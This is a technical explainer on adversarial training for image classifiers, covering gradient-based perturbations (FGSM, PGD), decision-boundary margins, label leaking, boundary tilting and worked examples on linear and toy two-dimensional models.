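# How gradient-based adversarial perturbations move training data toward the decision boundary

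## Adversarial training and the decision boundary

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to raise the model's error. For example, shifting each pixel of a photograph slightly can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly, even though the two versions look identical to a person. The developer computes these perturbations throughout training, adds them to the training images, and trains the model on the altered images with their original labels.

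The perturbations depend on the model's current state. The gradient shows which small change to an input would increase the model's loss most, and that change usually leads toward the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another. The perturbed training data may differ from the original data in location, shape and density.

### Scores, loss and gradient

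A classifier turns an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) into one number per class, the class score or logit. It predicts the class with the highest score. To train it, developers first convert the scores s_1, s_2, … into probabilities: the probability p_k of class k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = −log p_y

where y is the true class. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to lower the average loss.

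The same calculus also works with the weights held fixed and the input free to vary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient in terms of the scores. Because the probabilities sum to one, their formula rearranges to

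∇L = −Σ p_j ∇(s_y − s_j), summed over every wrong class j.

Each term in the gradient points in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and one rival class, weighted by that rival's probability. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, following the gradient means closing the gap to that rival.

### The boundary and the margin

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the score gap as the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes:

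φ(x) = s_y(x) − max s_j(x), over j ≠ y.

The model classifies x correctly when φ(x) is positive. The decision boundary for class y is the zero level set of φ, the inputs where the true class and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to this boundary.

A large gap between a model's output scores need not mean a large margin, which is the distance in input space from an example to the decision boundary. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, all the gaps grow tenfold, but the model makes the same decisions, so the boundary and every margin stay the same. The margin also depends on how steeply the gap falls on the way to the boundary. If the gap falls at a constant rate, the margin is the gap divided by that rate. A gap of 6 that falls by 30 per unit of distance gives a margin of 0.2, whereas a gap of 2 that falls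 by 4 per unit gives a margin of 0.5.

Researchers nevertheless use the gap as a stand-in, because a deep network's exact margin is intractable to compute. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), for example, adds a training penalty for gaps below 1, on the view that larger gaps suggest more robust predictions. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested the stand-in on 32 adversarially trained image classifiers. They estimated margins with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, then compared the ranking of test images by margin with the ranking by gap. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, 30 of the models scored between 0.68 and 0.85. The other two scored 0.28 and 0.43. They came from *MMA Training* (2018) and from the method of Xu and colleagues, both of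 which aim to enlarge the input margin itself. The gap is therefore a fair guide in most adversarially trained models, but measured distances are a safer basis for comparing methods that move the boundary in different ways.

### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

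minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. The label y stays the same because ε is supposed to be too small to change what the image shows.

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under a limit of ε, every pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images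 in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed a cheap answer to the inner problem. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a linear function of the input near x. A linear function under an ℓ∞ budget reaches its maximum when every pixel moves the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

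x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)).

For an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding single step divides the gradient by its own ℓ2 norm and multiplies it by ε.

The linear assumption does not hold well over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are linear within each of many small regions, and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions. It also found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The failure also shows up in training, where Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to attacks that take several steps.

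Their own choice was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here α is the step size, and Proj returns the point to the nearest allowed input if the step goes outside the budget. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss. For CIFAR-10, they started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps of size 2 on the 255-step scale. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the same step size, 2/255, and the same budget, 8/255.

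After the attack, an ordinary training step updates the weights using the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. By that theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, the weight gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole objective. These conditions don't hold in practice, because the loss of real networks has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

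### One PGD step on three pixels

In this example, an image has three pixels with values between 0 and 1. The original is x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.95), the budget is ε = 0.10 under the ℓ∞ norm, and the step size is α = 0.04. Earlier steps have brought the attack to (0.58, 0.17, 0.98), where the gradient of the loss is (0.6, −0.2, 0.3).

The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1), so the step leads to (0.62, 0.13, 1.02). Projection then checks each pixel separately:

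| Pixel | Original | Before the step | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pixel 1 has used up its budget. Pixel 3 has not, but it cannot be brighter than white.

With the same 0.10 budget in ℓ2, the attack keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. The gradient has length 0.7, so scaling it to a step of length 0.04 gives (0.034, −0.011, 0.017). The total displacement from the original is now about 0.130, which exceeds the budget, so projection multiplies it by 0.77. The resulting point is (0.588, 0.168, 0.986).

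Even before projection, the two steps go in different directions. The ℓ∞ step moves pixels 1 and 2 equally far, although the loss is three times as sensitive to pixel 1. As a result, the step makes an angle of about 25 degrees with the gradient. Whether a perturbation takes the shortest path to the boundary therefore depends on the norm used to measure distance.

### Manifold, features and robust accuracy

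Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a tiny part of the input space. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) follows the common assumption that this part is a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold. Training only on natural images encourages a classifier to place its decision boundary sensibly where it crosses this surface, but constrains the boundary much less elsewhere.

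Latent features are the activations of an inner layer of the network, usually a late one. Ngnawé and colleagues describe a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a linear layer that computes the class scores. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in the space of those features, even if it is curved in pixel space.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 50.0% after seven PGD steps, and 45.8% after twenty. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 published models, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been published in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One cause was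 gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack little useful information even though errors exist within the budget. On one model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in computer arithmetic, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard under the 8/255 perturbation budget. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%.

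### The claim in three parts

Zhang and Wang made their argument in the paper that introduced feature scattering, a way of perturbing a batch of images without labels. They held that label-driven perturbations lean heavily toward the decision boundary and pull the training data away from the original manifold, "potentially hindering the performance". That is three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

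1. Adversarial perturbations point toward the model's current decision boundary.
2. This changes the data that the model learns from.
3. The change harms the model.

Whether perturbations move data toward the decision boundary depends on what "toward" means. If it means shrinking the score gap φ between the correct class and the other class, the claim is true by construction for two classes, because the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + exp(−φ)) and raising it always lowers φ. A stricter reading requires the perturbation to point to the nearest boundary point, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same images and found many separate loss maxima of similar height, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. At most a few of these directions can be the shortest path to the boundary. Testing the stricter claim requires finding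 the nearest boundary point and comparing its direction with the perturbation's.

Adversarial perturbations move each training point by up to ε, so the data changes, but the structure of the set as a whole may not. Points could leave the manifold, bunch together, or mix with points of other classes. Checking for these changes requires measuring the whole perturbed set, not just individual perturbations. The measurements must be made at a known moment in training because each weight update moves the decision boundary, which changes the next perturbations.

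Harm is the hardest part to establish, since moving examples toward the boundary is arguably what makes adversarial training work. Mądry and colleagues picture each data point at the centre of a small box of allowed perturbations, and a robust boundary has to pass around the boxes. Training points near the edges of the boxes reveal where the model's boundary cuts through them. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly compared the method to searching for hard examples among noisy ones, and they tested random noise as a control. On handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. The last figure overstates the method's robustness because the test used the same weak attack as the training, but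 random noise clearly gave little or no protection.

Lower accuracy on unperturbed images is also not enough to prove that the pull toward the boundary does harm. Bunzel finds that the CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 budget score an average of 7.59 points lower than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Some of that gap could come from the difficulty of the task. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful, although the same networks learned well from natural images. To attribute the gap to the pull toward the boundary, an experiment has to vary the method for choosing the perturbations' direction while holding the budget, architecture and data fixed, then compare the resulting models under attacks strong enough to expose gradient masking.

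## A linear classifier on two Gaussian classes

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the exact direction of adversarial perturbations and their exact effect on the training data. If each class also follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), error rates have exact formulas, so a short calculation gives the effect of training on the perturbed data.

### Perturbations perpendicular to the boundary

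Call the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b.

It predicts +1 when f(x) is positive. The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The weight vector w is perpendicular to it. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, is

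L = log(1 + exp(−y f(x))),

and y f(x) is the score gap φ. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

∇L = −y · q(x) · w,

where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The input x affects only the length of this gradient. Its direction is −w for every positive example and +w for every negative one.

An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε therefore moves x perpendicular to the boundary, to x − εy·w/‖w‖₂. The signed distance to the boundary, y f(x)/‖w‖₂, is positive for correctly classified points and negative for misclassified ones. The perturbation lowers this distance by ε.

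An ℓ∞ perturbation moves x to x − εy·sign(w). This reduces the score gap by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the signed distance by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if only one weight is non-zero, and √d if all d weights are equally large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the ratio could reach 55. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, FGSM is exact for this kind of model, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and taking more steps doesn't improve the result. FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate of their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

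Even for a linear classifier, the perturbation brings a point closer to the boundary only if the point starts on the correct side and more than ε/2 away. With ε = 1, a correctly classified point 0.3 from the boundary crosses it and ends up 0.7 away on the other side. A misclassified point moves farther from the boundary, for example from 0.2 to 1.2.

Every example in a class moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the class slides without changing its shape or internal density. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, show that the same shift is a worst case for the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score gap reaches 1. In a linear model, then, perturbations cannot bunch the points of a class together or stretch them out. They can only change where the two classes lie relative to each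 other. (Pixel limits are a small exception, since a white pixel cannot get brighter.)

### Why a network's gradient can miss the nearest boundary point

A network's loss gradient is made up of score-gap gradients. Each is perpendicular to the level set through x, the surface where that gap has the same value as at x. The shortest line from x to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary where they meet. In a linear model with two classes, the level sets are parallel to the boundary, so the loss gradient and the shortest line have the same direction, but in a network their directions can differ.

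One reason is curvature. Suppose the gap is φ = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², so the boundary is an ellipse with half-widths 2 and 1. At the point (1, 0.2), the loss gradient points 39 degrees above the horizontal, but the nearest boundary point lies in a direction 69 degrees above it. This 30-degree error adds little distance. The nearest boundary point is 0.63 away, and a straight step along the gradient meets the boundary after 0.70. Many tiny ℓ2 steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, reach a boundary point 0.65 from the start.

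Several rival classes can cause a larger error, because the loss gradient weights each rival by its probability, which depends on score gaps and not on distances. In the earlier margin example, a gap of 6 falling by 30 per unit of distance gave a margin of 0.2, and a gap of 2 falling by 4 gave 0.5. Suppose these are the gaps to rival classes A and B, and they fall in perpendicular directions. The boundary with A is nearer, but A has only e⁻⁴, or 0.018, times the probability of B. In relative terms, A contributes 0.018 × 30 = 0.55 to the gradient and B contributes 4, so the gradient points within 8 degrees of the direction to the more distant boundary, the one with B.

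The sign operation in ℓ∞ attacks also turns the step away from the gradient, by 25 degrees in the earlier three-pixel example. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the angle is about 37 degrees in high dimensions. For a flat boundary, the step is still the shortest route to the boundary in ℓ∞ distance.

### Two boundaries with almost the same accuracy

The positive class has mean (2, 0) and the negative class has mean (−2, 0). Within each class, the two coordinates are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The classes are equally common. Only the first coordinate carries information about the class.

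For a classifier with b = 0, the scores of the positive class also follow a bell curve, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, where μ is the class mean and Σ holds the variances. The error rate is

error = Φ(−w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The weights (1, 0) give a vertical boundary that uses only the first coordinate. The score has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the error is Φ(−2) = 2.3%. The weights (1, 3) give a tilted boundary. The mean score is still 2, because the second coordinate averages zero, and the standard deviation rises only to √1.09 = 1.044, so the error is Φ(−1.92) = 2.8%. The two models have nearly the same error on clean data, but the class mean is 2 from the vertical boundary and only 2/√10 = 0.63 from the tilted one.

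An ℓ2 perturbation with ε = 1 against the upright model moves the positive mean to (1, 0) and raises the error to 15.9%. Against the tilted model, a perturbation of the same size moves the positive class by (−0.32, −0.95) and raises the error to 87%. The shift in the second coordinate is 9.5 standard deviations, so the perturbed points lie where clean data almost never occur. About 34% of these points end up further from the boundary than they started.

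This makes precise Zhang and Wang's claim that perturbations tilt the data manifold where the boundary runs close to it and shrink the manifold where the boundary is far away. Perturbing the data against the tilted model turns the line between the two class means by 29 degrees and barely shortens it, from 4 to 3.87. Perturbing it against the upright model halves the line's length to 2 and leaves its direction unchanged. In both cases, the two classes move relative to each other but keep their shapes. Determining whether photographs also leave their manifold requires measurements on image classifiers.

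Suppose a developer freezes the data perturbed against the tilted model and trains a new linear classifier on them with the original labels. For two Gaussian classes of the same shape, the best weights are each coordinate's mean divided by its variance. Here they are (1.68/1, −0.95/0.01), or roughly (1, −56) after rescaling. The new classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, with its sign reversed. It makes almost no errors on the perturbed training data but classifies only 64% of clean data correctly.

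| Classifier | Weights | Class mean to boundary | Error on clean data | Error under ℓ2 attack on this model, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Tilted | (1, 3) | 0.63 | 2.8% | 87% |
| Trained on frozen perturbations from the tilted model | (1, −56) | 0.04 | 36% | nearly 100% |

If the frozen perturbations had come from the upright model instead, the perturbed means would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best classifier would again be (1, 0), with the same 2.3% error on clean data. The budget is the same in both cases, and every point moves perpendicular to the source model's boundary. The new classifier fails in the tilted case because the perturbations take their direction from the tilted boundary.

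### Boundary tilting

Training on unlimited data would not produce the weights (1, 3) in this example, because the upright model is slightly more accurate. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains how tilted boundaries can arise from limited data. It compares a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. The deviation angle is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. Here, the upright model is the nearest-centroid classifier, and the tilted model deviates from it by 72 degrees.

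If the data have no variance in some direction, a boundary can tilt along it by any angle short of 90 degrees without changing the predicted class of any data point. With a little variance, few points change class. In one Gaussian example, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points, but greatly reduces the distance from the data to the boundary.

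Their experiments link the tilt to overfitting. In one, the left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between classes, ignored the noisy half and matched the nearest-centroid classifier. Its prediction changed only when the right half turned visibly grey and then moved toward the other colour, so it had no adversarial examples in the usual sense. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the deviation angle stayed at about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the model fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. Barely visible changes could then alter its predictions.

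The same happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty, the deviation angle grew from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest between these extremes, so some tilt was useful. With the weakest penalties, the weights shifted to directions in which the images vary little, and test error rose again.

These results are solid for linear models, but extending them to deep networks is a hypothesis. Tanay and Griffin base it on the fact that the perturbations that fool overfitted linear models look like faint random noise, as do those that fool deep networks. They also found that the weight penalty no longer prevented tilt when the pixel values were first rescaled by their variance, which suggests that a remedy that works in pixel space may not work in a network's inner layers.

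### Label leaking

The classifier trained on the frozen data in the worked example has learned to use the perturbation to predict the class. In the clean data, the second coordinate contains no information about the class. After the perturbation, it averages −0.95 in the positive class and +0.95 in the negative class, with a spread of 0.1. The attack used the true label to choose its direction, so the perturbed input now encodes the label, an effect called label leaking.

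Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, discovered the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a large network on batches in which half the images carried FGSM perturbations, recomputed at every step. The network then classified FGSM images more accurately than unperturbed ones:

| Attack in training and testing | Unperturbed | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
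|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, uses the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step toward the least likely class, no true label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The budgets are in steps on the 255-step brightness scale. An attack that raises accuracy by ten points is helping the model. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They attribute the leak to the single gradient step being a simple, predictable transformation that a network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label. It also vanished with many-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

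The linear model fits this explanation because it is the extreme case of a predictable transformation, in which every example of a class receives the same perturbation. It also shows that taking many steps does not by itself prevent leaking, since a multi-step attack on a linear model ends at the same place as a single step and leaks just as much.

Withholding the true label from the attack prevents label leaking only to the extent that the resulting perturbation is hard to predict from the label. Suppose the attack on the tilted model uses the model's own prediction instead. The prediction is correct for 97.2% of clean points, so the second coordinate still reveals the label almost every time. With 1,000 classes, a step toward the least likely class probably reveals much less about which of the others is correct. Zhang and Wang likewise held that attacks aimed at other classes cannot fully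 eliminate label leaking.

Removing the leak did not make the ImageNet model robust, either. Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on steps toward the least likely class, then tested it against an attack that takes many small steps. At ε = 16, the network classified 23.2% of the images correctly, compared with 25.9% for an ordinarily trained network.

### Alternating between attack and full retraining

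The worked example covers one round of a process that a developer could repeat by attacking the new classifier, freezing those perturbations, and training again. The weights then cycle. The classifier (1, −56) has a negative second weight, so the next attack pushes the positive class up in the second coordinate, and the best response has weights of about (1, 50). The attack after that pushes the positive class down, and the best response is about (1, −50). The second weight changes sign every round, and accuracy on clean data stays near 65%.

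Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. They treat adversarial training as a game in which an adversary chooses a perturbation for each example and a trainer chooses the weights of a linear classifier. The two take turns, each making the best choice against the other's latest one. The features may follow any distribution, as long as they are independent within each class and have opposite means in the two classes. The adversary can change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget), and the trainer minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. A feature is non-robust if its class mean is at most ε from zero, so the adversary can push the mean to zero or past it.

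By their first theorem, a non-robust feature with a positive weight in one round has a zero or negative weight in the next, and vice versa. The proof follows the worked example. The adversary pushes the feature's mean past zero, so the trainer then does best by reversing the sign of the feature's weight.

The weights could still converge if they shrank toward zero while alternating in sign. To rule this out, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature, which matches the label with a fixed probability, and many weak features whose means are below ε/2. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on weights is large enough, the weak features keep a minimum share of the total weight in every round, so the weights never converge.

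Balcan and colleagues prove that the game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. They also prove that all equilibria have the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The perturbation in their construction moves each non-robust feature's mean exactly to zero, so the feature carries no usable signal. In the worked example, the perturbation leaves the second coordinate alone and moves the class means to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which makes the upright classifier the best response. Pushing each point as far as possible against the current model can thus be a poor way to build a training set, even though it is the strongest attack on that model.

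They also ran the alternating procedure on synthetic data with one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones. The model had 100% accuracy on clean data and zero robust accuracy. When they instead put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the loss and minimised that, the model used the robust feature instead of the weak ones and scored 70% on both measures.

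### Recomputing the perturbation at every weight update

Standard adversarial training usually updates the weights only once between attacks, so the non-convergence theorem does not directly apply to it. Balcan and colleagues tested the effect of additional updates on a linear classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s. With one weight step per attack, the alternating procedure was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss directly. One extra step reduced its robust accuracy by 10 points, and two extra steps reduced it by almost 20.

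They call the agreement at one step surprising, but it follows from the algebra. For logistic loss and an ℓ∞ budget, the loss at the worst perturbation is

log(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖₁)).

The derivative of ε‖w‖₁ with respect to each non-zero weight is ε times the sign of that weight. Holding the perturbation −εy·sign(w) fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss gives the same term, so the two procedures give the same update for a single step. They differ only when the weights keep changing while the perturbation stays fixed.

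As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the term ε‖w‖₁ that comes from recomputed perturbations resembles a standard penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the loss, so its influence fades for examples with a large enough score gap. With an ℓ2 budget, the term is ε‖w‖₂ instead, and the worst-case loss in the worked example is lowest at the upright boundary. This is because a non-zero second weight would make the scores more variable and the penalty term larger, without raising the average gap.

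In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study gradient descent on logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks. They assume that some linear classifier separates the training data under every allowed perturbation. With any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. Convergence is very slow, with the error shrinking like ln ln t / ln t after t steps.

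Some sign-flipping remains in a training set that Feng and Paudice construct from a single example, which has one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than the budget. The weights on the small coordinates oscillate around zero, and the loss goes up again infinitely often. For any fixed number of steps, they can choose the example so that the loss is still above a positive constant after those steps, whatever the step size. The direction of the weight vector still converges, because the weight on the large coordinate keeps growing and the oscillations become small in comparison.

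In the linear case, the damage in the worked example comes from training to completion on outdated perturbations. How far this applies to networks is uncertain. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AT-Field* that the game analysis requires independent features, which deep classifiers do not have. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) similarly argues that game-theoretic results on adversarial training rest on toy models and do not describe how practical training unfolds. A network also has no simple formula for its worst perturbation, so its developer cannot minimise the worst-case loss directly.

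### Frozen perturbations and spurious features

Frozen perturbations are still useful for theory because they give a fixed data set to analyze instead of one that keeps changing. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use them to study spurious features, which match the label in most of the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A common example is a bird classifier that relies on the background because most waterbirds in its training photographs appear over water.

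The model has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with probability ζ. Each is Gaussian around its own mean. The analysis first finds the most accurate linear classifier on clean data and perturbs the data once against it. It then finds the most accurate linear classifier on the perturbed data and tests it on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

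Wang and colleagues prove a formula for the accuracy of any linear classifier w on the perturbed data:

accuracy = ½ · [1 + Σ r_a · erf( (μ_a − εΔ)·w / √(2wᵀΣw) )], summed over groups a.

Here a group is a combination of label and spurious feature, r_a is its share of the data, and μ_a is its mean, with signs reversed for negative labels. The vector Δ is the direction of the perturbation, and erf is a rescaled version of Φ. The perturbation only shifts the group means and leaves the variances unchanged. With a single group, the formula reduces to the one in the worked example and gives the same 87% error for the tilted model. Another theorem gives an equation for the weight that the best classifier on perturbed data puts on the spurious feature relative to the core one.

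Because the theorems do not determine in general whether the perturbations help or harm accuracy, Wang and colleagues solved the equations numerically for many combinations of means and values of ζ, with unit variances and a small budget of ε = 0.01. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and agreed with the label most of the time. ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of settings when the agreement was moderate, and also under strong agreement if the core feature was easier to separate.

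A rough calculation explains the ℓ∞ pattern. Suppose both features have means of ±2, and the spurious one agrees with the label 75% of the time. Among positive examples, the core feature then averages 2, but the spurious feature averages only 1, because a quarter of its values are centred on −2. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts the same ε from both averages, which reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion, so the next classifier relies more on the core feature. If the spurious feature has the larger average, the next classifier relies more on that feature instead. An ℓ2 perturbation shifts the feature with the largest weight most, so it lacks this bias toward the stronger signal.

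Wang and colleagues checked the results on synthetic data with two input dimensions, training linear classifiers both in two stages, with frozen perturbations, and with perturbations recomputed at every step. Gains and losses followed a similar pattern in both. This supports using frozen perturbations as a stand-in for standard adversarial training, but the test conditions were favourable. The perturbation budget was a hundredth of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation of the first coordinate in the worked example, and the perturbations came from the most accurate linear classifier rather than one tilted by overfitting. They ran no tests on real images, where the separability of a feature is hard to measure or adjust, and they leave a full theory of per-step training as an open problem.

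## Perturbation arrows on two-dimensional toy data

In a linear model, adversarial perturbations move every point of a class in the same direction and by the same distance, so the class keeps its shape. With a curved boundary, the perturbations differ from point to point and can spread a class out or squeeze it together. This is easy to see in two-dimensional data because one plot can show every point, its perturbation and the whole decision boundary.

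### Drawing and reading a perturbation field

To draw a perturbation field, a researcher trains a model on unperturbed data and freezes its weights, since the arrows depend on them. The researcher then perturbs each labelled point using an attack with a stated budget and draws an arrow from the original point to the perturbed one. Finally, the researcher evaluates the model on a fine grid to find the decision boundary and draws it over the arrows.

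Three numbers summarise a field:

- The cosine of the angle between the arrow and the boundary normal, which here means the line from the point to the nearest boundary point. A cosine of 1 is the shortest route to the boundary, 0 is sideways, and −1 is directly away.
- The change in distance to the boundary from the start of the arrow to its end.
- The share of points that cross, meaning that the model classifies them correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it.

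Reporting only one of these measures can mislead. For the tilted linear model of the previous section, with ε = 1, the cosine is 1 for every correctly classified point. Yet 84% of the points cross the boundary, and some of those end up farther from it than they started.

### A circular boundary

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1, with one class inside and the other outside, and the score gap depends only on the distance from the centre. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.4 then moves inner points straight outward and outer points straight inward. An inner point at radius 0.5 moves to 0.9, and an outer point at 1.5 moves to 1.1. Both points start 0.5 from the boundary and end 0.1 from it, without crossing. Both arrows have a cosine of 1 with the direction to the nearest boundary point.

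The three summary numbers are identical for these two points, but the density around them changes in opposite ways. Inner points on a thin ring of radius 0.5 move to a ring of radius 0.9 with the same thickness and a larger circumference, so the local density falls to 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of its old value. Outer points move from a ring of radius 1.5 to one of radius 1.1, so their density rises by a factor of 1.5/1.1, or 1.36.

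The divergence of the field measures this effect. It is the rate at which neighbouring arrows spread apart. Here it equals ε/r for inner points and −ε/r for outer ones, and the perturbation divides the density by one plus the divergence:

| Starting radius | Final radius | Divergence | Density multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inner class) | 0.9 | +0.80 | 1/1.80 = 0.56 |
| 1.5 (outer class) | 1.1 | −0.27 | 1/0.73 = 1.36 |

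For other fields, this rule is an approximation that works when the arrows change slowly from point to point. In a linear model, the divergence within each class is zero, so the class keeps its density.

The perturbation can also change the shape of a class. If the inner class fills a disc of radius 0.5, its perturbed version is a ring between radii 0.4 and 0.9.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a single sign step with ε = 0.4 moves every inner point 0.4 away from the axes in both coordinates. Inner points in the same quadrant all move in the same direction, so their density does not change, but the four groups separate and leave a cross-shaped gap 0.8 wide along the axes. The outer points move toward the axes, where the groups from different quadrants overlap. Whether a class bunches up therefore depends on the norm as well as the boundary.

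### Two published pictures

Zhang and Wang support their claim with a three-panel figure that shows the original data, the data after label-driven perturbation, and the data after feature scattering. The boundary drawn over the data comes from a clean model. They offer the middle panel as evidence that label-driven perturbation moves the data toward this boundary. They do not say how they generated the points, which model they trained or what perturbation budget they used, and their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), repeats the caption without these details. The figure does not show the effect of training on the perturbed points, so it can illustrate the direction of the perturbations but not any harm from them.

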